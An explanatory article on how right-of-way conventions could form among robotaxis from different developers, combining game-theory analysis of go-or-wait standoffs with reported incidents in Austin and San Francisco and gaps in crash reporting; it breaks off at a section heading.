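# How driving conventions form among autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers

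## Conventions, right of way and how a driving system chooses to go or wait

A driving convention is a regular way of sharing the road that drivers follow because they expect other drivers to follow it. Examples include keeping left in Britain and any settled habit about who goes first when two cars reach a gap that only one can use. Human drivers learn these conventions from lessons, the law and each other. Autonomous vehicles, in which a driving system (software and sensors) replaces the human driver, now reach the same gaps, and sometimes meet each other there. Several companies, usually called developers, build and train these systems separately. A developer may not be the company that makes the car. When cars from two developers meet, they usually exchange no messages, so each system has to use the other car's position and movement to decide whether to go or wait.

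In August 2026, Phil Farrelly, a London black-cab driver, turned into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge. *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports his account that two autonomous vehicles had met while travelling in opposite directions on a one-lane road, and that neither got out until the safety drivers (the people who sit at the wheel during tests) took over. This is the account of one man who arrived after the cars had got stuck, and it does not name the companies. The British developer Wayve, Alphabet's Waymo and the Chinese firm Baidu were all testing in London around then, so the two cars may have come from different developers or from the same one.

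### What makes a habit a convention

The usual starting point is the definition that the philosopher David Lewis gave in his book *Convention* (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out and discusses. Take a group of people who keep landing in the same kind of situation. A regularity in how they behave there is a convention if five things are true:

1. Everyone follows it.
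2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. They all rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Each of them wants everyone to follow it, provided that all the others, or all but one, do.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, that each would want everyone to follow on the same terms.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on up.

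Driving on the right in the United States easily meets the conditions for a convention. An American driver keeps right because others do, would prefer that any stray driver kept right too, and would move to the left if everybody else did. The fifth condition makes the habit arbitrary, and some philosophers think arbitrariness comes in degrees, which seems right for roads. The rule that the car already inside the gap comes out first has an alternative, in which that car backs up, but this is clumsy, so the rule is less of a convention than driving on one side of the road.

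If conventions require common knowledge, software may not be able to have them, but philosophers have disputed that requirement even for people. The encyclopedia cites Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one. Burge argues that they still speak by convention, because the arbitrariness lies in their situation and not in their beliefs. On that reading, a car can follow a convention without representing the alternative anywhere in its code, as long as its behaviour depends on what it predicts other vehicles will do and some other pattern would have worked as well.

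Conventions differ from laws, though the two often overlap. If Parliament repealed the rule about keeping left tonight, British drivers would still keep left tomorrow, because nobody would want to be the only one on the right. Speed limits are much less self-sustaining and mostly need police and cameras to enforce them. Right of way is the legal priority of one road user over another where their paths conflict. The rules in *The Official Highway Code* "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance"; they advise drivers when to give way. Such rules settle who must wait, but when they put that duty on neither driver, or on both, the drivers need another way to decide who goes first.

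Drivers often use courtesy, which means giving up a turn that was theirs to take. This can go wrong when drivers interpret a signal differently. Under rules 110 and 111 of the Highway Code, in its chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers may flash their headlights only to show that they are there, and must never assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. Many British drivers nevertheless use it as one. Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* describes a near miss in which a driver flashes, a second car pulls out of a side road, and a third driver, Emily, has to brake hard. The flash may have been for the car in the side road or for Emily. A courtesy signal becomes a convention when everyone reads it the same way, even if the rulebook disallows it, but it can be worse than no signal if only half of drivers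 read it that way.

### The go-or-wait game

In game theory, a coordination game is a situation in which each party's best action depends on matching, or complementing, what the others do. The economist Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, describes one with two drivers approaching a crossroads, each of whom can slow down or keep going. If one slows, both get through and one loses a little time. If both slow, they still have to settle who goes first, which is worse for both. The worst outcome is when neither slows.

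The table uses illustrative numbers with the same ordering. Each entry is the payoff to "this car", and the other car's payoffs follow the same table.

| | Other car waits | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | 3 | −10 |
| This car waits | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the two cars are equally far from the gap and equally fast, no sign gives either priority, and nothing else distinguishes them. Any reasoning that leads one to go will lead the other to go too. Each can still choose at random, and the solution that treats both alike is a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes with a probability *p* such that neither could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

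If the other car goes with probability *p*, the expected value of going is 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 3 − 13*p*, and the expected value of waiting is 2*p*. A driver has reason to randomise only if these are equal, so 3 − 13*p* = 2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.2.

The result is poor. Both cars wait 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), both go 4% of the time, and exactly one uses the gap in the remaining 32%. Each driver expects a payoff of 0.4. Selfishness explains little of this, because even if the two drivers agreed beforehand on the shared probability of going that was best for them jointly, they would choose one in six and expect only about 0.42. They lack symmetry breaking, meaning anything that makes two parties in the same position act differently.

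In practice cars get another try a moment later. If both stick to 0.2 at every try, there is still about a one-in-four chance that neither has moved after three tries, and when the deadlock does break, one time in nine it breaks with both cars moving at once. (Drivers who took the later tries into account would choose a different probability, so this is only a rough picture.)

If the collision penalty is *C*, the same algebra gives *p* = 3/(5 + *C*), so each car goes less often as the penalty grows. When *C* rises from 10 to 100, each car goes less than 3% of the time, both wait 94% of the time, and the expected payoff drops to about 0.06. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a game with a much smaller penalty, in which two people meet over something worth 9 and each loses only 1 if they clash. Each claims it with probability 0.9, so both claim it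 81% of the time. A larger penalty therefore makes clashes rarer and stalemates more common. Developers have strong reason to set a very high penalty for collisions, so two careful driving systems with no way to break the symmetry would probably get stuck far more often than they hit each other.

Any convention that determines who goes solves the problem, whether it favours the car on the right, the car heading downhill or the car with the lower number plate. The driver who goes gets 3 and the driver who waits gets 2. Neither gains by deviating, because the one who should wait would get −10 by going, and the one who should go would get 0 by waiting. Even a driver who had to wait every time would get 2, five times the expected payoff from randomising.

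There is a wrinkle about which game this is. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* also imagines a driver at an intersection in a country without traffic rules, and also arrives at a biased coin, but it models the encounter as Chicken. In Chicken, the driver who gives way would prefer the other to give way as well. In the go-or-wait game the waiting driver prefers the other to get on with it, since two waiting cars leave the gap empty. That preference is Lewis's fourth condition, and it is why a priority rule for a narrow gap counts as a convention under his definition while a rule for Chicken does not. (Sugden would count both.)

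Convention may also explain why drivers get cross when someone breaks a priority rule. Sugden (2005) argues in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* that a rule is likely to acquire moral force when nearly everyone follows it and each follower benefits if the people they deal with follow it too. A priority rule meets both conditions, so a habit that began as a convenience becomes a norm, something drivers think they owe one another. Lewis expected this to happen to conventions generally. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that it need not, because rational agents could keep a convention going without ever regarding it as a norm. Driving systems seem to be plausible examples of such agents.

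### Focal points and traffic lights

The arithmetic shows that some rule is worth having, but not which one. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked his students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. Grand Central has no higher payoff than other meeting places, but it stands out. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. In Myerson's summary, anything in a shared culture, history or environment that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead people to expect each other to play it, which makes playing it rational.

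On a narrow street, the focal point for deciding who goes first could be which vehicle arrived first, which has a lay-by beside it, or which is a bus. People recognise these features partly because they have experience of the same traffic. Two driving systems share a focal point only if both pick out the same feature and measure it in the same way. Suppose both follow "first to arrive goes", but one times arrival from the moment a car stops and the other from the moment its front bumper crosses a line. Each can then correctly conclude, by its own measure, that it arrived first, or each can conclude that it arrived second.

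A traffic light avoids this problem by giving both drivers a shared external signal that directs one to go and the other to wait. If the light favours each car half the time, each driver's expected payoff in the go-or-wait game is 2.5, compared with 0.4 when they randomise independently. The light needs little policing, because a driver who faces red and believes the cross traffic has green does better by stopping. The economist Robert Aumann called this kind of solution a correlated equilibrium, in which players tie their actions to a common signal and none gains by ignoring it. Some philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf, think that conventions in general are best understood this way. On that view, arrival order and the slope of the road serve as common signals too, though they are harder to read than a traffic light.

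### How a driving system decides

No driving system looks up a payoff table at the kerb, but the pieces of the game are all in there somewhere. Waymo (2024) describes its system as one that perceives its surroundings and other road users, predicts their behaviour, and plans a route through them in real time. For a car that meets an oncoming van at a narrow gap, the steps run roughly like this:

1. Perceive. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce a picture of the scene: a van, 20 metres off, slowing, with parked cars on both sides.
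2. Predict. A model estimates what the van may do next. Perhaps it will probably stop, with some chance that it comes through.
3. Plan. The system generates possible paths and speeds for its own car and selects one, such as going now, stopping short or pulling in behind a parked car.
4. Check and repeat. The car starts to move, the van reacts, and the system runs the whole loop again a fraction of a second later.

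The game applies to the second step. With the payoffs above, going is better than waiting only if the predicted chance that the other car will go is below 20%. If the collision penalty is 100, that threshold falls below 3%. If both vehicles run the same software and are in mirror-image positions, they make the same prediction and the same choice. Both then creep forward, detect each other's movement, and stop.

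The most obvious place for a convention in such a system is a hand-written rule. Waymo's cars have a separate layer of software that checks each proposed path before the car follows it, and according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer tests those paths against physical limits and traffic law. Such a check can stop a car from going when someone else has the right of way, but it helps less when two cars are both lawfully waiting.

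A driving system can also learn a convention through its prediction model, without any rule that states it. If the model has learned that oncoming drivers usually wait when there is a parked car on their side, the planner will go when it sees a driver in that position. The car then follows the local custom because it expects the other driver to follow it. Prediction and planning can also be closely linked. A slide in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows a single model that outputs both the car's own driving actions and its predictions about other road users.

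Training data is a third source of conventions. Wayve came closest to a clean test of this when it took a model trained in Britain to American roads, where cars drive on the other side. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that performance lagged at first, improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data, and came close to the British level after 500 hours, which the company had collected in eight weeks. These are Wayve's own figures for overall driving performance, and they don't isolate any single convention. Still, they suggest that a learned policy (the rule that turns what a driving system observes into steering and speed) can pick up a country's driving habits from examples, whereas a more traditional system often needs extensive re-engineering.

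Finally, a convention can come from the reward used in training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its system partly by reinforcement learning, in which the software acts in a simulator and is rewarded or penalised for what it does. A separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving on criteria including safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress and comfortable braking. A reward can specify a convention directly, for example by penalising a failure to yield to the right. If it only penalises crashes and delay, it amounts to the earlier payoff table, which scores the conventions equally. The convention the policy learns then depends heavily on how the other cars in the simulator behave. Those cars may imitate human drivers or, in what researchers call self-play, be copies of the policy itself.

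### Three ways to a shared norm

Cars from two developers could come to agree on which car goes first even if the developers never communicate. This can happen in three main ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

The first is mutual adaptation, in which each side adjusts to the other until their behavior fits together. People do this at the roadside within seconds, and in larger populations a common rule can spread through many small encounters. For fleets, developers make much of the adjustment off the road. Waymo describes a cycle in which the Critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and it releases the revised system after simulation and safety checks. If two developers both run cycles like this, their cars could converge on compatible behavior. But both companies could also see the same standoff in their logs and release updates that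 make their cars back off sooner, with the result that both cars reverse. Evidence for this route would be encounters that get smoother with exposure, and perhaps different habits in cities with different mixes of fleets.

Two fleets can inherit the same convention from human drivers without any contact with each other. If both systems learned from people who drive in London, both may give way as Londoners do the first time they meet. This is least reliable where human drivers settle who goes first with a wave, a nod or a flash of the lights, because a system can copy the car's movement and miss the gesture that made it safe. The human influence may also weaken over time. Waymo once relied heavily on data from human driving, but by its 2025 account its driverless mileage far exceeded its manual mileage, and it feeds the driverless miles back into training. That data still includes the human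 drivers around its cars, but it also increasingly includes the earlier choices of Waymo's own system.

Under specification, a legislature, a standards body or a group of engineers from several companies writes the rule down, and every developer builds to it. Of the three, only specification could work on the first day for cars with nothing in common in their training. But the rule has to cover the situation the cars are in, and developers have to interpret it the same way. If two cars meet in a one-lane street and both faithfully follow "Give way to oncoming traffic", the result is the jam near Tower Bridge.

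When a car waits for an oncoming van, an observer can't easily tell why. The car may be following a programmed rule, imitating human drivers, or avoiding an action that previously turned out badly. A single system can combine all three.

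## Robotaxi standoffs on narrow streets in Austin and San Francisco

A video that spread on social media in late October 2026 shows driverless taxis from three companies stuck on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. A white Waymo Jaguar faces a Zoox between two rows of parked cars, and a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, is stuck with them. The Zoox, made by an Amazon-owned company of the same name, is box-shaped and has no steering wheel or pedals. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, a short post on a blog about autonomous driving, Herger (2026) called it the first three-way showdown on film.

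The fullest written account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user's upload to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, which disclaims responsibility for it. It relays a description from the person filming, who said that the Waymo kept edging forward and would not make way, while the Cybercab tried reversing to let the other side through. After several moves back and forth, they were still stuck. The headline says that none of the cars would yield, which does not fit the description of the Cybercab reversing. Neither account describes what the Zoox did or how the standoff ended. It seems that no established news outlet has covered the encounter and that none of the three companies has commented in public. The jam was filmed, but the details of which car moved forward and which reversed come mostly from one bystander.

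If the bystander was right, this was odder than a simple refusal to yield, because the street stayed blocked even though one car pressed on while another backed away, which is the good outcome in the go-or-wait game. Part of the trouble may have been where the cars stood. If the Cybercab was behind the Zoox, for example, backing up would have achieved nothing until the Zoox backed up too. Developers can also agree on which car should go first but disagree about how much room it needs. The Cybercab may have left a space that its own software counted as enough and the Waymo's did not, then rolled forward again when the Waymo didn't come through.

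凤凰网 blames the standoff on separate algorithms that cannot negotiate priority with each other, and says human drivers would have settled it with eye contact or a gesture. That is plausible, but three human drivers can also get stuck between parked cars, and we can't tell from one clip whether they would have done better.

### How many cars share the streets

The same account describes Austin as the only city in the world where all three companies' robotaxi services operate. This may well be true, but it is unproven. The account gives no source, and the claim depends on what counts as a service. Waymo has offered paid rides in Austin since March 2025, Zoox began putting vehicles there in March 2026, and Tesla opened the Cybercab to the public on 4 September 2026. But INDmoney, an investment site, reported that same month that Zoox ran a paid public service only in Las Vegas, with its other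 cities still at testing or limited-rider stages. San Francisco had at least two of the three services, since EVMagz reports that Zoox began offering free rides there to members of its early-rider programme in November 2025.

Data on fleet sizes are also patchy. 凤凰网 reports that Waymo has about 250 cars in Austin, covering 140 square miles. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla had more than 1,000 vehicles registered to its robotaxi service in late October, but that figure covers all of Texas. Fortune (2025) reported that Zoox had a test fleet of about 50 vehicles across Las Vegas and San Francisco in December 2025, before it reached Austin.

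Growth matters more than the exact totals, because the number of possible meetings between two companies' cars grows with the product of their fleet sizes. If half of Tesla's Texas vehicles were in Austin, 250 Waymos and 500 Teslas would form 125,000 possible pairs, about four times the number of Waymo–Waymo pairs. If both fleets doubled on the same streets, the number of cross-company pairs would quadruple. Encounters that were rare in 2025 could become routine without any change in how the cars behave.

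### Cars on the wrong side of the line

A second Austin standoff followed within days. Chase Dowling was riding in a Cybercab when a Waymo stopped nose to nose with it and a second Waymo pulled up behind. On 3 November, Dowling posted a photograph taken inside the Cybercab, where the screen still read "Arriving soon". Asked whether the Waymo was going the wrong way, Dowling said it had "turned right at the light directly into the wrong lane", according to Alvarez.

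Both companies' cars keep right nearly all the time, and by the passenger's account one of them failed to, so a missing convention did not cause the standoff. The coordination problem came afterwards. The second Waymo was blocking the Cybercab from backing up, so either the first Waymo had to back up or the other two cars had to reverse one after the other. Having two of the three cars in the same fleet did not prevent the jam.

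A similar near miss happened earlier in Austin, in February 2026, when a driverless Tesla swerved away from a Waymo that was turning onto the road. In the video, the Tesla appeared to cross the yellow lines. Shaikh (2026), in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths*, reported the influencer's view that the Waymo had come out at a steeper angle than expected. Waymo did not immediately reply to a request for comment. Zoox has had similar trouble. EVMagz notes that the company issued a recall in December 2025 over software that made some of its vehicles cross centre lines and block crosswalks.

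Reports of close calls between different companies' autonomous vehicles predate the robotaxi services. Fortune (2015) relayed a Reuters report that a Google test car had cut off one from the supplier Delphi, forcing it to abandon a lane change. The source was a Delphi employee riding in the company's car, but Delphi soon disputed the report, saying the two vehicles had not come close.

Of the three Austin cases from 2026, only the October one looks like a failure to settle who goes first. The other two seem to have started because a car was somewhere it shouldn't have been. A better shared priority rule would not have prevented either, though it might have helped the cars get out of the second.

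### Standoffs within one fleet

Standoffs also occur between cars from the same company, so different software can't be the only cause. Most of these cases have involved Waymo, partly because it has by far the most cars.

On 6 December 2025 a TikTok user posted a video of three Waymos on a steep dead-end street in San Francisco's North Beach. Two had touched and stopped, blocking a third that was coming downhill and a man who had just driven out of his garage. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reported the company's explanation that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, obtained a fuller explanation: both cars were empty, and a roadside team recovered them and drove them manually back to the depot. Landymore, in *Two Self-Driving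 Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo*, gives a slightly different ending, in which a worker backed one car out, after which the other drove off and then stopped again.

The two cars in what the bystander called a "standoff" had already collided, so they weren't waiting for each other in the way the go-or-wait game describes. As InsideEVs' *‘Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!’* explains, a Waymo that detects an abnormal force brings itself to a controlled stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, and remote staff then review what its sensors recorded. Any failure to coordinate happened before the collision, when the two cars were manoeuvring in a space too small for both, and the video begins too late to show it.

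Zhou also describes a case from November 2024 that matches the game more closely. Two Waymos had stopped behind an Amazon van on a San Francisco street. A third, coming the other way, had stopped while apparently trying to pass the same van, with a fourth behind it. The cars on both sides of the narrow gap ran the same software, and none of them moved during the clip.

Identical software can cause a jam even when no vehicles are in conflict. Herger (2026) reports in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* that 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco in November 2026. The van had apparently parked in the lane, and every Waymo waited behind it rather than illegally cross a double solid line. Among 23 human drivers, at least one would almost certainly have been willing to cross.

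The best-documented case happened in a San Francisco parking lot that Waymo was renting in the summer of 2024 for its cars to wait in at night. The cars began honking at each other, sometimes at four in the morning. ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) reported that Randol White, who lived in the building next door, had put up with the noise for a few weeks. The honking came from a safety feature, described in heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*, that sounds a Waymo's horn when another vehicle reverses towards it. This is useful on a street, where the reversing driver is usually a person who will hear the horn and brake. But in the lot, Waymos were constantly backing towards each other, and the honking spread in a chain reaction.

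Waymo had introduced the honking feature that January to prevent low-speed collisions. On a Tuesday in August, it announced a software update to keep the cars quiet, but Newser reports that the trouble returned the same night. Waymo then said its first fix had stopped the honking in the lot but had led to a jam on the adjoining street, where White had filmed six of the cars apparently stuck at the end of a line. Waymo made a second fix on Wednesday, and White said it seemed to work.

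These were the easiest conditions for mutual adaptation, because Waymo owned every car, could see every log, and could change all the cars at once. Even so, its first change moved the problem elsewhere. If half the cars in the lot had belonged to Zoox, Waymo could have changed only its own half and would have had to guess how Zoox's cars would respond.

### Why identical software gets stuck

The arithmetic behind these jams is short. Divide a standoff into rounds, each long enough for a car to start moving and for the other to notice. In every round one car goes with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, independently. The standoff ends when exactly one goes, which happens if the first goes and the second waits, or the reverse:

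chance of ending in a given round = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

If both cars wait, nothing changes. If both go, we assume they brake in time and start over. The average number of rounds is 1 divided by the chance that exactly one car goes in a given round.

Two cautious cars with *p* = *q* = 0.05 have a 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 chance of resolving the standoff in each round, so they need about 10.5 rounds on average. If each round lasts two seconds, the average standoff lasts 21 seconds, but about one in twenty would still be going after a minute. If one car always goes and the other always waits, the standoff always ends in the first round.

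When both cars run the same software and see mirror-image scenes, *p* and *q* are equal, and the chance becomes 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is never more than one half, whatever the engineers do to *p*:

| Chance that each car goes, per round | Chance that exactly one goes | Average rounds to clear | Average number of rounds in which both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 10.5 | 0.03 |
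| 0.2 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The last column shows that bolder cars lurch at each other more often. Cars that go half the time clear the street quickly, but they lurch at each other an average of once every two standoffs. Software that makes cars bolder the longer they wait does not solve the problem. If both cars become bolder at the same rate, they move down the table together and still need at least two rounds on average.

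Fully deterministic software is even worse, because *p* and *q* are then both 0 or both 1 and the standoff never ends. In practice, sensor noise, a slope or a badly parked van usually gives the two cars slightly different inputs, which is probably why most such meetings resolve on their own and are never filmed.

Cars from different developers could therefore have an advantage, since their probabilities will rarely be equal. Write *p* = *m* + *d* and *q* = *m* − *d*, where *m* is the pair's average probability and *d* is how far each car is from it. The chance of ending the standoff in a given round is 2*m*(1 − *m*) + 2*d*², so for a given average any difference helps, and a larger one helps more. A car at 0.9 facing one at 0.1 clears in about 1.2 rounds on average. When both companies build very careful cars, the difference between them helps very little, because a car at 0.1 facing one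 that never goes still needs 10 rounds, compared with the original 10.5.

The model leaves out, among other things, that real cars watch each other continuously, can reverse, and can learn from how long the other has already waited. No developer publishes its value of *p*. Still, the model explains why a fleet's cars can each drive very well alone but jam when two of them meet.

### Random delays, tie-breaks and human help

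A random delay is the simplest remedy. Each car picks a waiting time at random and starts when the time is up, unless the other has already begun to move. If the times are spread evenly between 0 and 5 seconds and a car needs half a second to detect the other's start, the two clash only when their times fall within half a second of each other, which happens 19% of the time. Otherwise the first car starts after less than two seconds on average. Extending the range to 10 seconds cuts clashes to just under 10% and roughly doubles the wait. Early Ethernet networks used much the same method when two computers transmitted at once.

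Random delay also works between cars from different developers, who don't have to choose the same range of delays or even know that the other uses random delay. But each car must give way once the other has clearly started. The car that starts must also keep going when the other moves slightly, or both will return to creeping and braking.

Fixed tie-breaks are faster because they settle a standoff in one round. For example, in a head-on standoff, the car whose compass heading is between 0 and 179 degrees could go first. Two cars facing each other on a straight street point in opposite directions, so the rule picks exactly one of them, and each car can apply it without receiving a message. A company could introduce such a convention across its own fleet overnight.

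A fixed tie-break can fail when two companies choose different rules. For example, Waymo might decide by compass direction while Tesla lets the car facing uphill go first. If the two rules were unrelated, they would agree on which car goes first on about half of all streets. On a quarter of streets both cars would go, and on the remaining quarter both would wait. Because the rules are fixed, trying again would not help, and the two fleets would jam at the same spots every day. A sensible design would probably try the tie-break first and switch to a random delay after one or two failed rounds. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla have not described using either remedy in a standoff.

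The publicly known remedy for a standoff is human intervention. According to InsideEVs, Waymo's remote specialists cannot steer the car with a joystick, but they can send guidance that lets it attempt a route out. If that fails, the company may send a team to move it. The trade site EVwire, writing about two Waymos that collided in a Phoenix car park, says more loosely that a remote operator usually takes over when the cars get into standoffs in depots. A person who can see both cars can break the symmetry immediately by telling one of them to wait.

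Getting stopped robotaxis moving again can be slow. A South of Market resident told KTVU that people get stuck behind Waymos for 10 or 15 minutes, and Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who sat behind two of them at a traffic light for 50 minutes before calling the police. Remote help could also run short when many cars stop at once, as Waymos did across San Francisco in the power cut described in Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Field workers can't get into a Zoox and drive it away, because it has no steering wheel.

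When the two cars belong to different companies, they have separate control rooms. If each operator sees only their own car's cameras and advises it to wait until the other car has moved, the operators face the same go-or-wait problem as the cars. They need each other's phone numbers, or a police officer at the scene who can call both.

### What the incident reports leave out

Bystanders' videos are a poor guide to how common these standoffs are, because people film standoffs for being funny and rarely post clips of a Zoox and a Waymo passing each other without trouble. Official reports are also a poor guide, because they are designed to track crashes.

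The main federal source is the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It obliges companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Under the current version, NHTSA receives reports of the most severe crashes within five days and of the less severe ones monthly. NHTSA lists three kinds of crash in the monthly group:

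- those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage
- those in which the reporting company's car was the only vehicle involved
- those in which that car struck another vehicle or object, as opposed to being struck

Each of these needs a crash. Three robotaxis that block a street for twenty minutes without touching do not create a federal record.

Two San Francisco encounters in which an autonomous car gave way entered NHTSA's data only because the other driver misjudged the gap by a few inches. According to the NHTSA reports, a Waymo on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides stopped to yield to an oncoming van in October 2025, and the van scraped it while passing. In May 2025, a Zoox test vehicle slowed for a van with a trailer that was taking up part of both lanes. The Zoox's operator took over and stopped, but the van scraped the vehicle.

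The reports also give little information about the other party. The Waymo narrative calls it "a van". NHTSA sorts the crashes in its charts by the automation system engaged in the reporting company's vehicle, which gives no information about the other vehicle. Zhou found that the data on more than 1,400 Waymo crashes up to November 2025 did not distinguish collisions with human-driven vehicles from collisions with other autonomous ones. Companies can include such details in the narrative. For example, one Waymo report from the Austin area, summarised by Government Technology, specifies that a raccoon ran into the road from the left.

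Collisions between two cars of the same company can be just as hard to spot. Waymo (2025) explains in the release notes for its safety data that one case takes up two rows because a single federal report covered two Waymos, one of them legally parked. Without that note, a reader could easily mistake the rows for two separate crashes.

A crash between a Zoox and a Waymo might appear once or twice in NHTSA's crash data. NHTSA no longer requires several companies to report the same crash unless they hold different information. Zoox and Waymo would each have their own sensor logs, so both would probably still file. A researcher could then look for pairs of reports from different companies with the same city, month and time of day. The search would be slow because the exact date and street are redacted from the public narratives and there are many reports to compare. A tally by the car site ClubAlfa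 put the cumulative totals at 2,009 incidents for Waymo, 139 for Zoox and 18 for Tesla's robotaxis by mid-June 2026.

News searches up to early December 2026 found no crash between driverless cars from different companies. The closest recent case was the near miss in Austin that February. There may still have been a crash, because NHTSA's records could include a minor collision in which the other robotaxi was listed only as a passenger car.

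Companies with deployed fleets in California must file collision reports and now also a quarterly summary of "vehicle immobilizations", under requirements from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026). Automotive Fleet reports that the rules also require data on system failures, hard braking and miles travelled. Inside Global Tech notes that police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance since July 2026. The immobilization summary could include a San Francisco standoff that ends with a recovery team, even if the cars never touched, but it may omit one that the cars resolve themselves after four minutes. The quarterly total also would not show whether the obstacle was a fallen tree, a delivery van or another company's robotaxi. Both cross-company standoffs of 2026 took place in Texas, so California's rules did not cover them.

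Before these rules, San Francisco learned of many street blockages from complaints. A California State Assembly paper quotes a warning that many people would not think to call 911 in these circumstances, so the complaints almost certainly undercount the blockages.

Calculating a standoff rate requires knowing how often a Waymo meets a Zoox or a Tesla at a gap that only one of them can use. The companies could probably estimate this from their own logs, at least when the other car is a recognisable model such as the Cybercab, but none of them publishes it. Most do not even disclose how many miles their cars drive, which already prevents researchers from comparing crash rates between companies, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) explains. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the October jam in Austin was one failure in a hundred such meetings or one in a hundred thousand,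 or whether the rate is falling as the fleets adapt to each other.

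## Four-way stops and dark traffic signals

A four-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, has a rule for who goes first, whereas the robotaxis in Austin had no rule for which of them should back up. The first car to stop goes first, and if two stop together, the one on the left lets the one on the right go. American drivers learn this before they get a licence, and every developer in the United States can program its cars to follow it, so a four-way stop ought to be one of the easier places for two companies' cars to meet.

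### The rule and its gaps

Under California's *Vehicle Code section 21800*, a driver must yield to any vehicle that has already entered the intersection from another road. When two vehicles enter an all-way stop at the same time, the driver on the left yields to the one on the immediate right. The New York driver's manual, as Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) quote it in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, applies the same tie-break when two drivers *stop* at the same time. The two rules differ when a car stops first and then waits. By custom it keeps its turn, but the California section doesn't give it priority over a car that enters while it waits.

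The tie-break works for three cars. If they come from the south, east and north, the southern car waits for the eastern one on its right, the eastern car waits for the northern one, and the northern car goes because nobody is on its right. With a fourth car from the west, every car has another on its right, so none of them moves if all four obey the rule.

The deadlock ends once any one car goes. If the southern car goes first, the western car has nobody on its right and can go next, followed by the northern car and then the eastern. The four drivers therefore only need to settle on a first car, but the rule doesn't determine which one. If each of four identical cars goes with a probability of 5% per round, as in the model of standoffs on narrow streets, exactly one goes in about 17% of rounds, and the wait averages six rounds. Two cars this cautious wait more than ten rounds on average,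 because there are fewer chances for one of them to start. With bolder cars, which go with a probability of 50% per round, four take longer than two, averaging four rounds instead of two.

Two cars can also get stuck if their driving systems define a tie differently. Cars almost never stop at exactly the same instant, so a system has to treat stops within some tolerance as simultaneous. Suppose the developer of the car on the left sets this at a full second, the developer of the car on the right sets it at half a second, and the left car stops 0.7 seconds before the right car. The left car treats this as a tie and yields to the car on its right, while the right car waits because the left car stopped first.

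| | Left car's conclusion | Right car's conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left car uses 0.5 s, right car uses 1 s | "I was first": go | "Tie, and I am on the right": go | Both go |
| Left car uses 1 s, right car uses 0.5 s | "Tie, and I am on the left": wait | "The other car was first": wait | Both wait |

Both systems follow the law in both rows, but whether the cars both start at once or both wait depends on which company's car is on the left. These failures are hypothetical, because no developer publishes its tolerance.

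### Drivers who never quite stop

The rule also assumes that cars stop. In 2009 a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, according to ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?*, which summarises a New York Times report. The other drivers slowed down but kept rolling, as many drivers do. Instead of the written rule, they were following a looser convention in which slowing down is enough to claim a place in the order.

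Google later worked on letting its car inch forward at four-way stops and look for an opening. Inching forward shows other drivers that the car means to go, and lets the car find out whether they will hold back before it commits itself. Human drivers already used this signal, so Google could adopt it without getting anyone else to change.

Inching forward is not a very precise signal, though. In the same article, John Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin, points out that drivers usually settle who goes first by eye contact, and asks where the eyes are in an autonomous vehicle. If two driving systems both inch forward and both stop when the other moves, they repeat the creeping and braking described earlier.

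### The San Francisco power cut

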